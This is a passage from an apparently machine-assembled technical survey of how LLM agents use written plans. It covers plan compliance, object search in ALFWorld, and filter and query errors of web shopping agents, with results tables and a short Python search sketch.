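| Fewer than 4 | 53.3% | 66.7% | 91.7% |
| 4–5 | 36.7% | 36.5% | 49.6% |
| 6–7 | 21.4% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 8–10 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| More than 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Part of this decline comes from how the program measures order. A single unmatched step counts as a failure, so each extra step is another chance for the agent to skip something or for the program to miss something the agent did. The long plans were also often of a different kind. Gemma's sequential plans averaged 4.3 steps and its hierarchical plans 10. DeepSeek's few search plans averaged nearly 17 because search plans list alternatives. An agent that finds the tomato on the countertop has no reason to try the route that starts at the fridge.

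People also find it hard to judge whether an agent followed the plan's order. Two raters independently judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's agreement with each rater was similarly weak (0.31 and 0.34), so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The broader finding that agents often depart from a plan in their prompt is more reliable, because it holds for three models on three benchmarks.

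### What a text plan and an enforced plan did for success

The table below gives the main results as success rates. The fixed-plan column shows results for the predefined pattern, and the last column shows whichever of the four patterns did best.

| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan as text | Fixed plan, enforced | Best enforced pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 91.8% (search) |
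| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 79.6% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4 | 11.2% | 15.3% | 51.5% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% (search) |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 5.2% (search) |
| Mind2Web, Gemma-4 | 5.1% | 4.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% (predefined) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
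| SWE-bench, Gemma-4 | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 58.0% (search) |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.2% | 33.8% | 36.4% | 57.7% (search) |
| WebArena, Gemma-4 | 31.8% | 30.4% | 29.0% | 37.8% (hierarchical) |

A plan as text changed success by less than five points in all twelve rows, raising it in six and lowering it in six. The best enforced pattern beat the text plan in every row. The largest gains were on ALFWorld, where success rose from 15.3% to 60.0% with Gemma-4 and from 48.0% to 91.8% with DeepSeek-V4. Oota and colleagues conclude that the largest gains come from executing a plan through a matching program.

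The fixed-plan results make this conclusion less certain. They are the study's closest test of enforcement alone, because the agent has one plan and one attempt, as it does with a text plan. With DeepSeek and Qwen, the effect of enforcing a fixed plan ranged from a 10.0-point loss in success to an 8.0-point gain. Only Gemma gained a lot, and on ALFWorld all four patterns raised its success rate to between 49.5% and 60.0%. Since such different patterns helped about equally, the more likely explanation is that Gemma performed poorly with the plain ReAct loop.

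Better plans didn't explain the gains either. On ALFWorld, another model scored each plan from DeepSeek and Qwen from 0 to 3 without seeing what the agent did with it. The correlation between this score and success was never above 0.18, so the score accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. DeepSeek's text plans averaged 2.84 and its search plans 2.53.

Plan quality may still matter. Most plans scored close to the maximum, and with so little variation a correlation would be hard to detect. The judge also had no information about where the objects were, so a plan that wrongly sent the agent to the fridge could score as well as one that sent it to the right countertop.

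### Extra attempts and other explanations

Search, the pattern that produced the 91.8%, averaged 3.3 full attempts per ALFWorld game. To measure how much the extra attempts contributed, Oota and colleagues ran the agent without a plan three times per game and had the same kind of judge choose one attempt. The judge saw a summary of each attempt but not whether it had succeeded.

| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 |
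|---|---|---|
| No plan, one attempt | 44.0% | 53.5% |
| No plan, three attempts, the judge picks one | 52.6% | 66.4% |
| No plan, three attempts, any success counts | 60.0% | 75.8% |
| Search | 91.8% | 79.6% |

Three attempts and a judge produced about half of search's gain over a single attempt when the model was Qwen, but less than a fifth when it was DeepSeek, so something else about search must have helped. It may be variety, because the search prompt calls for plans that differ meaningfully, for example in the object's expected location, whereas three ordinary attempts may all begin in the same wrong place. On SWE-bench, search had no advantage over three attempts without a plan.

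Search's success did not come from keeping steps in order, because its plans are competing alternatives. Oota and colleagues don't apply the order measure to them.

The hierarchical pattern is a better test of structure because it doesn't restart the game. It solved 84.0% of the ALFWorld games with DeepSeek and 71.4% with Qwen, far more than with a text plan. But it completed its whole plan in only 37.1% of DeepSeek's games, so in nearly half of all games the agent reached the goal with part of the plan undone. The sequential pattern completed every plan, but this means less because the replanner kept rewriting the remaining steps, and it solved only 63.3% of the games. The hierarchical pattern's advantage may come from giving the model one small job at a time, as in ADaPT, or from making more model calls.

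Retries also complicate the comparison between patterns. Oota and colleagues write that three tries of the hierarchical pattern reached 96.3% with DeepSeek, which would be higher than a single run of search. Their table of retries, however, lists 96.3% for two runs of search and 97.8% for three. Running all four patterns once and counting any success gave 95.3%, so repeating one good pattern worked at least as well as using four different ones.

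Agents weren't good at picking a pattern. When DeepSeek chose one for each ALFWorld game, it succeeded 72.1% of the time, about 20 percentage points below its rate when it used search every time. Shuffling its choices among the games would have produced about the same result, as it would for the other models and benchmarks the team tested this way. Worked examples showing which pattern suited which task usually raised the success rate, in one case from 65.6% to 81.2%.

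The study is good evidence that the scaffold around a plan matters more than having the plan in the prompt, but much weaker evidence that agents succeed because they follow their plans. A direct test of the second claim would keep the executor, plan, contexts and number of attempts the same, and vary only whether the executor may depart from the plan.

### Programming agents and the plans people give them

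Many programming agents start with a plan that a person wrote. In SWE-agent, a widely studied scaffold, the plan is to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 SWE-agent trajectories from GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a smaller coding model. They varied the plan in eight ways, including removing it.

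They give partial credit for order. If a plan has *m* phases and *i*ₖ is the step at which phase *k* first appears, then

$$\text{order} = \frac{\text{length of the longest increasing subsequence of } (i_1, \dots, i_m)}{m}$$

In one example, the agent writes a reproduction test at step 1, looks for the relevant code only at step 5, patches it at step 8 and validates the patch at step 10. The plan puts finding the code before writing the test, so the step numbers in plan order are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, which contains three of the four steps, so the score is 3/4. A second score measures the share of planned phases that appear, and a third penalises phases outside the plan. The overall score is the geometric mean of all three, which here would be 0.91 if the agent did nothing outside the plan.

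Compliance depended on the model. Devstral-small went through all the planned phases in order but added others, mainly to run the repository's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 stayed within the plan but often skipped phases. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. As a result, its failed attempts appeared more compliant than its successful ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Because difficulty affects both compliance and success, a simple correlation between them can mislead.

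The experiments that changed the plan are more informative. Removing it lowered success for all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1 and only slight for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly worked in a similar way without the plan. Liu and colleagues also report that a plan with a missing phase can be worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with one that left out only that phase, so omitting a step from a plan may discourage a model from doing it. DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence about planning, because on 349 of the 497 bugs its attempt with the incomplete plan broke down due to wrongly formatted tool calls.

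Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models but raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as the context fills with code and error messages. But the reminders may have helped the other three models by restating the goal rather than by making them follow the plan's phases more closely.

### When leaving the plan is right

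Without a plan, each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one. Many of these were luck, but 31 across the four models remained when Liu and colleagues counted only bugs with a consistent result over three runs of the standard plan. They found that in these cases the model had often followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug first, written a faulty test, and then kept changing its patch to pass that test, without success. With no plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. An agent that had noticed the faulty test would have been right to leave the plan. Liu and colleagues caution that a model may have got the patch right because it had seen the solution in training.

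When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small usually wrote the test first anyway, which helps to confirm the bug before anyone changes the code. Liu and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't simply maximise compliance with plans. They suggest using compliance as a signal of when an agent may need a reminder or a new plan.

Sometimes an agent should give up its goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) includes tasks that no plan can solve, and the agents almost never recognised them. Two of the four models, GPT-4o and a Flash model, made 27 of the 32 correct detections, but even they missed most of the unsolvable tasks. The paper recommends including impossible tasks in agent tests, since a success rate on solvable tasks can't reveal this weakness.

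### Written plans and models that reason at length

Early planning methods used models that wrote little before each action. Newer reasoning models produce long chains of thought first, and they may work out a plan there without help from the scaffold. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (January 2026) argues that this isn't enough. It treats step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, one that picks whatever looks best now, and proves that such a policy can be arbitrarily far from the best one on long tasks. Looking even one step ahead strictly improves it. This supports considering the consequences of actions, which writing a list of subtasks doesn't necessarily involve.

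*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) offers some early, indirect evidence. On a set of planning problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct plans 93.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for GPT-4o. But in ReAct loops, GPT-4o did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 in both ALFWorld (89.1% to 83.6%) and WebShop (81.8% to 78.2%). Those gaps are only three and two tasks out of 55. This suggests that skill at writing plans doesn't carry over directly to acting, although no agent in the study had a separate written plan.

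*DeliveryBench* (2025) compared agents with and without an explicit plan in a simulated courier job. The plan raised the net profit of GPT-5, a reasoning model, and of Qwen2.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned more with a plan but spent so much that its net profit fell. It recharged its electric scooter when the battery already had enough charge and bought things it didn't need yet.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison of an agent with and without planning in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. Their scaffold asks the model for a plan at the start, lets it update the plan with a tool, and adds the current version to its input at every turn. They turned off all three planning features and left everything else the same. The results for the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks are below.

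| Model | Success without plan | Success with plan | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Only the smallest model's success rate changed by more than chance could easily explain. Without a plan, it ended 68.6% of its runs before editing any file, and the plan cut that to 27.8%. For the two strongest models, the plan mainly reduced the cost per task, by about 30%. Fan and colleagues traced the saving largely to the models checking less after the edit. Skipping checks is efficient if the checks were redundant, but success also fell slightly, and a skipped check could be harder to notice in work without a hidden test suite. On 89 command-line tasks,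 the plan again did not raise the success rates of the three larger models.

These results and the small effects of text plans in Oota and colleagues' study suggest that capable models now gain little accuracy from a plan in the prompt. All three models in that study had reasoning switched on. GPT-5's higher profit in *DeliveryBench* is an exception, and few of the studies used the strongest models of late 2026. The results also do not rule out larger gains from scaffolds that use a plan to divide the work.

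A written plan can still be useful to the person directing the agent. Kumar and colleagues had 24 people build spreadsheets with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without the planning mode. The finished workbooks didn't differ notably, but people made fewer corrections afterwards and preferred working with the plan, partly because the agent asked them questions before it started. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that the plan files developers keep alongside their code mostly cover the steps to implement, the files to change and how to test the result. It is still unknown whether such files lead to better code. The study proposes to test this by comparing how often teams have to undo changes made with and without a plan file.

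## Missed objects

An agent misses an object when the object is in the house but the agent doesn't pick it up. It may never look in the right place, it may look there and overlook the object in the game's reply, or it may take a different object. The trajectory shows which of these happened. For example, if the target is an egg, none of the game's replies mentions one when the agent hasn't looked in the right place, but a reply does list one when the agent has overlooked it.

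| | Never found | Overlooked (made-up example) | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Heat an egg and put it in the garbage can | The same | Put a clean cloth on the countertop |
| Start | Opens the fridge: no egg | Opens the fridge: no egg | Picks up a hand towel |
| Middle | Searches the countertops, shelves, cabinets and drawers: no egg | Goes to the garbage can, which holds an apple and two eggs | Tries to clean the towel and put it on the countertop |
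| End | Checks the last stove burner and runs out of steps | Goes to a shelf to look for an egg | Repeats this until it runs out of steps |

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the first run, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 30 steps. The egg was in the garbage can, where the agent was supposed to put it after heating it. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (Dutta and Hsiao, 2024) reports the towel run, which used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Both agents used ReAct prompting without a separate planner, so agents can miss objects even without a plan.

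Missed objects are a common cause of failure in larger homes, accounting for 23 of ReAcTree's 39 failures. Choi and colleagues counted 13 failed searches, 8 cases where the agent confused objects and 2 where it overlooked the target. Six of the failed searches were incomplete, and most of the others involved loops within one room or needless revisits.

### The step budget

Suppose a house has 20 containers, 12 of them closed, and the agent has 50 actions to put a clean mug on a table. Reaching a container takes one action, and opening a closed one takes another. In the worst case, the mug is in the last container the agent checks.

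| Part of the task | Actions |
|---|---|
| Reach all 20 containers | 20 |
| Open the 12 closed ones | 12 |
| Take the mug, go to the sink, clean it, go to the table, put it down | 5 |
| Left over | 13 |

If the mug is equally likely to be anywhere, an agent that never repeats a place finds it after checking 10.5 containers on average, which takes about 17 actions. Containers stay open, so a revisit takes one action, or two if the agent tries to open the container again. In the worst case, the agent has enough actions left for 13 one-action revisits but only 6 two-action revisits.

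An agent with no memory of its search does much worse. If it picks one of the 20 containers at random each time, the 45 actions available for searching allow about 35 visits, since it spends about ten on opening doors. The chance that it never picks the right container is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{35} \approx 0.17$$

It therefore fails about one game in six, while an agent that remembers where it has looked always finishes.

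Memory matters even more with two objects, because the agent can carry only one at a time. The agent needs three actions to take, carry and put down each object, so a full search and two deliveries take 38. If it found the first object in the *k*-th container and starts its second search from the beginning, it repeats *k* visits and may need 38 + *k* actions. It can run out of steps if *k* is more than 12.

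### How a plan can cause the failure

A planner that lists likely places at the start may leave out the right one or put it too late. Sonnet had no written list, but it worked through the kinds of furniture where people keep food and dishes. It searched 20 of the kitchen's 25 places, ten of which had doors. Reaching all 20 and opening the ten doors takes exactly 30 actions, so the agent probably wasted none on revisits. It ran out of steps before it tried the garbage can. A fixed plan that listed only those 20 places would never have reached the can, even with more steps.

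A plan can also be wrong about where an object is. Dutta and Hsiao's agent had to put a cool tomato in the microwave. It went to the fridge, found no tomato there, and kept trying to take one until the attempt ended. Their method, SALA, has the model write a new plan after each failed attempt. The new plan was to look somewhere else, and the agent found the tomato on a countertop.

Replanning helps only if the planner drops the assumption that failed. In another game, the fridge contained no lettuce, but every new plan still included a search for lettuce there, and the agent never succeeded. Ordinary ReAct solved the same game in 14 steps.

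Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, measured how a wrong location affects an agent's success rate. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on ALFWorld with GiGPO, a form of reinforcement learning. It solved 91.8% of the unseen games without a hint, 99.3% when the task description included a true hint about the object's location, and 64.9% when the hint was false. In every game with a false hint, the agent went to the named place first. That trip takes only an action or two, so most of the drop probably came from a poorer search afterwards. A planner's wrong guess about a location could lower success in a similar way.

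A vague subtask such as "find the mug" takes up one line of the plan but can require a search of up to 32 actions. The executor has to keep track of where it has looked, and Dutta and Hsiao found that small models often don't. Asked to examine a CD under a desk lamp, Gemma first tried to pick up the lamp. When that failed, it looked for the CD only in places it had already searched.

Training can give an agent a fixed search order too. *Align While Search* (2025) tested a fine-tuned agent in homes that resembled its training homes but had the objects in different places. The agent repeated room orders from its training in 84.5% of its searches.

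### HiPlan: milestones and hints

In *HIPLAN*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) supplement a written plan with guidance at every step. They first had GPT-4o divide 500 solved ALFWorld games into milestones, such as finding a bar of soap or taking it to the garbage can. The average game had about six milestones.

For a new game, HiPlan retrieves the two most similar solved games, and the model writes a list of milestones based on them. Before each action, HiPlan also retrieves two examples of the current milestone and writes a hint. The hint describes the agent's situation, the current milestone and what remains to be done, and it corrects the last action if necessary.

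With Llama 3.3 70B, HiPlan solved 94% of the 134 unseen games, compared with 50% for ReAct and 79% for TRAD, which retrieves pieces of solved games without a list of milestones. With Mixtral 8x22B, HiPlan solved 82%, ReAct 59% and TRAD 78%. Part of HiPlan's lead over ReAct comes from its access to the 500 solved games, since ReAct had only the examples in its prompt. The milestones alone helped modestly, and the hints added another 11 to 32 percentage points.

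HiPlan's failures show the limits of milestones. In one game, the goal was again to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. The agent spent more than 40 steps reopening the same fridge and drawers, and trying to visit a dining table that didn't exist, before it found the egg in the can. Searching all 20 containers in the house would have taken fewer steps. Li and colleagues attribute such loops partly to HiPlan's lack of a detailed memory.

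In another game, the agent looked for an apple without success and eventually took a tomato, so a failed search can turn into a wrong object. A third failure was a faulty completion judgement, in which the agent put a tomato in the microwave without cooling it first. (HiPlan's mistakes in WebShop are mostly of other kinds, such as buying without choosing the right size.)

### What a plan can cure

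A program can easily do what these agents failed to do, which is to visit every container and remember the result. This sketch uses commands like AdaPlanner's:

```python
to_search = sorted(all_places, key=likelihood, reverse=True)

def find(target):
    while to_search:
        place = to_search[0]
        observation = agent.goto(place)
        if "closed" in observation:
            observation = agent.open_receptacle(place)
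        match = re.search(rf"\b{target} \d+", observation)
        if match:
            return match.group(), place
        to_search.pop(0)
    return None
```

The list `to_search` exists outside the function, so a second search continues where the first one stopped. The function removes a place from the list only if the target isn't there, because one place may hold two targets. It looks for the target's name as a whole word followed by a number, so it doesn't stop at a pencil when the target is a pen. In a two-object task, the list should leave out the destination, or the agent will pick up the first object again.

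Chen and Chen wrote a similar script, Patrol, which uses no language model. It ranks the furniture by how often each piece held the target's type of object in the training games, and stops searching when it sees the target. Then it carries out a fixed sequence of actions for the type of task. Patrol solved all 134 unseen games in an average of 9.7 steps, and 138 of the 140 seen games.

In one of the script's two failures, a ladle was on a dining table that came after 27 cabinets in the search order. In the other, the script was at a drawer and tried to go to a desk in the same spot. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the script never looked at the desk.

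A fixed search order can therefore work very well if it covers the whole house and starts with likely places. Patrol learned those places from the training games, where objects tend to be in similar spots, but a prompted agent in an unfamiliar home has only its general knowledge.

The script also needs to check whether its actions worked. When Chen and Chen made 30% of its attempts to take, put down or change objects fail, its success on unseen games fell to 33.6%. A rule to repeat any action that got the reply "Nothing happens" restored success to 100% and added fewer than two steps per game.

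A model can also control the search itself while consulting a program that tracks where each object could still be, such as the one Kumar and colleagues built. When Sonnet queried the program for the egg's location, it returned seven equally likely places. After Sonnet had searched five of them, only the sink and the garbage can remained. It found the egg on its ninth action and finished the task on its twentieth. Six of the actions in between were unnecessary, because a separate action checker gave the agent an incorrect instruction to put the egg inside the microwave before heating it.

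In tests with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, a list of places left to search consistently helped more than a record of what the agent had already seen. But the list was initially based on the game's own rules about where objects can start, so eggs, for example, never start in cabinets or drawers. Part of the list's advantage therefore comes from information that a real household agent wouldn't have.

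Joining subtasks with Or, which makes them alternatives, can extend a search to other rooms. In one of Choi and colleagues' tasks, the wine was in the bedroom. ReAct searched only the kitchen, even with a record of the objects it had seen. ReAcTree used Or to join searches of the kitchen, living room and bedroom, and found the wine.

### Tasks with two objects

In one of Dutta and Hsiao's traces of a "pick two" game, the agent had to put two pillows on a sofa. It tried to take "pillow 2" from the sofa, where there was only pillow 1, and then wrongly concluded that it had finished. SALA's next plan listed an armchair, a side table and four cabinets as places to look, and the agent found the second pillow on the armchair.

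Several recent papers report success by task type. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) tests GiG, a method that uses a graph to help choose actions. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) tests an agent that uses a model of its environment, and *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) compares how well six models choose actions. The table lists some of their results beside older ones.

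| Agent and year | Language model | Two objects | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 12% | 43% |
| ADaPT, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 53% | 72% |
| ReAct, 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 50% |
| HiPlan, 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 94% |
| ReAct, January 2026 | Qwen3-235B | 41% | 61% |
| GiG, January 2026 | Qwen3-235B | 100% | 97% |
| ReAct, October 2026 | Gemma 4 26B | 24% | 20% |
| World-model agent, October 2026 | Gemma 4 26B | 41% | 66% |
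| The same, within five tries | Gemma 4 26B | 94% | 84% |
| Best of six on two objects, November 2026 | Qwen, constrained | 82% | 58% |

There are only 17 two-object games, so each one accounts for about six percentage points of the success rate. Prompts and settings also differ, so comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons between years. Within each paper, the added structure considerably raised success on two-object games.

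Two-object games are often, but not always, among the hardest. All six models in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* succeeded more often on them (53% to 82%) than on heating games (9% to 30%). In one test from *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), GPT-4o also did slightly better on two-object games (59%) than on heating games (52%). The success rates don't show why an agent failed, and a two-object game also gives it more chances to run out of steps or stop early.

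Small models may need training to succeed at these games. *PACE* (2026) left them out of its tests because success stayed below 10% after fine-tuning on examples. It also cites results of 65% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning, depending on the method.

### Teaching agents to explore

One explanation for poor searching is that agents learn from examples with the searching removed. Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Clearing the Fog* that only about 0.1% of the actions in the human demonstrations used to train WebShop agents went back or on to another page of results. Agents trained on these demonstrations hardly explored, even after reinforcement learning. An agent that never tries another page can't learn that doing so sometimes helps.

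The SAFARI method first has GPT-4o produce examples that include wrong turns. GPT-4o keeps its history as a tree with a note on each action, so it can mark a branch as a dead end and return to an earlier point. In one task, the agent had to freeze orange juice. Its notes marked a drawer, a cupboard and the workshop as dead ends and listed the fridge and freezer as unexamined, so it went back to the kitchen.

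SAFARI generates five attempts per task and selects the one with the highest reward after subtracting a small penalty for each step. It then trains a smaller model on the selected attempts that fully succeeded. Next, it compares the smaller model's action with GPT-4o's at the same point. It estimates the value of each action by playing the task to the end five times, and trains the smaller model to prefer the better action.

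Guan and colleagues tested SAFARI on WebShop, database queries and ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. They did not test it on ALFWorld. The scores below are average rewards from 0 to 1.

| Agent | WebShop | Database queries | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, best earlier training method | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.568 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAFARI | 0.721 | 0.726 | 0.606 |
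| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 0.577 | 0.636 | 0.716 |
| GPT-4o, tree with notes | 0.706 | 0.728 | 0.758 |

Llama gained only two to five points, though a second small model gained five to eleven. For GPT-4o, the record seems to matter more than an instruction to explore. On WebShop, such an instruction raised its score only from 0.577 to 0.595, while the tree with notes raised it to 0.706.

Guan and colleagues also report that exploration helps most on hard tasks, but their evidence is weak because they sorted the requests by the earlier method's scores. On the 44 WebShop requests where the earlier method did worst, SAFARI raised the average reward from 0.23 to 0.45. On the 80 where the earlier method had a perfect score, SAFARI scored 0.89. Any agent that makes different mistakes from the earlier method would tend to gain on the first group and lose on the second.

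Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method on ALFWorld in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. During training, they subtract a small penalty from the reward whenever a reply from the game exactly matches an earlier one in the same attempt. This discourages the agent from going back to an unchanged drawer or taking another action that returns "Nothing happens". The penalty also applies to some useful revisits, so the reward for completing the task has to outweigh it.

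### What remains in strong models

Strong models now miss few objects in ALFWorld. Kumar and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 solved most of the games even with 30 steps instead of 50, and the list of remaining places mainly saved it a few steps. The list helped Sonnet much more in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only what is in front of it. Some of Qwen3.8-Max's 24 ALFWorld failures under ReAct may have come from missed objects, but we can't tell how many from its success rate.

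Trained agents can also score highly even when they observe poorly. Many of these agents receive a list of permitted actions at every step, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears on it only if the bowl is there. Chen and Chen deleted the text of every observation and left the list in place. The GiGPO agent still solved 74.6% of the unseen games. When they also added false "take" actions to the list, the agent solved 23.9%.

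Results from ALFWorld may not carry over to homes where the agent has to move a body through space. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes single runs by Claude Opus 5.5, which writes code to control the agent. It completed an ALFWorld lamp task in 8 rounds. In a simulation where it had to find a couch, walk up to it and sit down, it failed after 70 rounds, though it may have had trouble walking or sitting rather than finding the couch.

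## Wrong search queries and filters

An agent makes a search error when it turns a request into a query, filter, sort order or menu choice that leaves out the right item or lets in wrong ones. A program can check every place to look in a house because there are only a few dozen, but an online shop may have a million products, so an agent has to narrow them down before it opens any.

### Queries, filters and item checks

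A text query ranks items by how well their listings match its words, so a poor query pushes the right product down the list. A filter removes items based on the data the shop holds about each one, such as price or colour. In an item check, the agent opens a product's page and reads the description and options to determine whether it fits.

Suppose each page of results has room for *k* products. Let *s*(*d*) be the score of product *d* for the query, and let *F*(*d*) be true if *d* passes every active filter. Ignoring ties, the right product *g* is on the first page when

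$$F(g)\ \text{is true} \quad\text{and}\quad \big|\{d : F(d)\ \text{and}\ s(d) > s(g)\}\big| < k$$

Filters help by removing products that rank above the one the agent is looking for. But if a filter excludes that product, the agent won't find it however many pages of results it checks. Sorting by price or rating replaces the original ranking with another, and choosing a department from a menu works like a filter.

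WebShop has no filters, so an agent there can go wrong only in its query, its reading of the results or its choice of product. Live shops have filters, which depend on sellers entering the data correctly.

### One request from start to finish

In this made-up example, a parent wants a green waterproof jacket for an eight-year-old, under 40 dollars, with a detachable hood. Only one product fits. Its listing is titled "Kids' waterproof rain jacket" and gives only the default colour, yellow, at 34 dollars. The product page offers green for 37 dollars and mentions the detachable hood. The shop's search returns only listings that contain every word of the query, ten to a page.

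| The agent's choice | Products left | Position of the right jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Query "green waterproof kids jacket age 8 detachable hood" | 0 | Not listed |
| Query "kids jacket" | 640 | 212th, on page 22 |
| Query "kids rain jacket" | 48 | 15th, on page 2 |
| The same, with filters for age 8 and under $40 | 22 | 7th, on page 1 |
| The same, with a filter for green | 6 | Removed, because the listing gives only yellow |

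The first query is so specific that it returns nothing, and the second is so broad that the jacket appears far down the results. The third query and the first two filters work well. The filter for green then removes the only product that meets the request and leaves six others, all green, the right size and under 40 dollars. An agent that buys the best of these gets a jacket with a sewn-on hood.

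The agent has to remove the colour filter and open the jackets one by one to succeed. On the seventh page it finds green in the colour menu and the hood in the description. It should select the colour and size before it checks the price, since green costs three dollars more than the listed price.

### Why the error is silent

An agent that opens the wrong drawer in ALFWorld sees that there is no egg in it. A shopping agent with the wrong filter sees a page of plausible jackets. A plan might include this state check at the end of its search subtask:

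```python
results = agent.search("kids rain jacket", colour="green", max_price=40)
assert len(results) > 0
```

The check passes, and every later subtask works on the wrong six products. The agent can compare them carefully, pick the best one and select the right size, and still have no chance of success. The query that found nothing does less harm, because the same check detects it. (Many shops return loosely related products instead of an empty page, which makes even that error silent.)

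A stricter check could test whether every result is green and under 40 dollars. It would detect wrong items that a filter had let in, but it would pass here too, because the page doesn't show the items that a filter removed.

*Explorer* is not needed to see how this looks in practice on live sites, but its sample of failures includes a typical case.

The 2025 paper reviews 20 failed attempts by a trained web agent and describes results that met only some of the constraints, such as women's clothes in the right size but the wrong type or colour.

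Agents make search errors with or without a plan, but a plan can make these errors harder to correct. Once the scaffold has marked "search" as complete, the executor may receive only the results and no instruction to check them.

### Longer pages of results

In 2023, Prasad and colleagues tested whether agents do worse when they see more products at once, using 40 WebShop requests.

| Agent | 3 products a page | 10 products a page |
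|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.5% (11 requests) | 20.0% (8) |
| ADaPT | 47.5% (19) | 42.5% (17) |

Forty requests are too few to support the paper's conclusions that longer pages make the task harder and that ADaPT helps more on harder tasks. With longer pages, ReAct succeeded on only three fewer requests and ADaPT on two fewer, so ADaPT's lead grew from eight requests to nine.

Longer pages could also help, because they are more likely to include the right product. REPL-Plan did better when its code compared 20 products instead of 3, so the effect of page length may depend on whether the model or a program keeps track of the candidates.

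Tests still often use pages that list only a few products. When Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-Max in 2026, the shop showed at most three products a page, so we can't tell from their results how a strong model handles longer pages. Their agents also had to return to the start page before each new search, so rewording a query took an extra step.

### Filter errors on live websites

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. OpenAI's Operator did best, completing 61.3% of tasks according to human judges, while four of the others completed about 30%. Filter and sorting errors made up 57.7% of Operator's errors, compared with 19.6% for navigation errors. If each failed task counts as one error, Operator got a filter or sort order wrong in about a fifth of all tasks. It had particular trouble with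 numbers and dates, either overlooking them or entering the wrong range.

Xue and colleagues found that Operator used filters more effectively than the other agents, which relied too much on keyword searches. They break down the errors only for Operator.

Some filter choices count as errors only under strict scoring. Xue and colleagues built an automatic judge that agrees with people about 85% of the time. It must fail an agent that filters for products under 25 dollars when the request is for under 50, even though every product shown meets the request. That rule makes sense if the user wants to see all the options, but it is harsh if the user wants just one. The judge must also fail an agent that types all the requirements into the search box, because a search ranking can't guarantee that every result meets them.

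Tests that compare an agent with a recorded sequence of clicks can be even stricter, because they can count reasonable actions as errors. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) sorted Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors in one such test. In 11.4% of them, the agent had used the filters differently or in another order, such as size before colour. Another 39.2% were other reasonable actions, including using the search box instead of filters.

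*DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores the parts of a shopping request separately. Its 150 requests combine product attributes such as brand and colour, filters such as a minimum rating or free returns, and a sort order such as lowest price.

| Agent | Attributes | Filters | Sort order | Whole request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 52.0% | 22.4% | 20.5% | 10.7% |
| WebVoyager | 40.7% | 38.0% | 23.9% | 16.0% |
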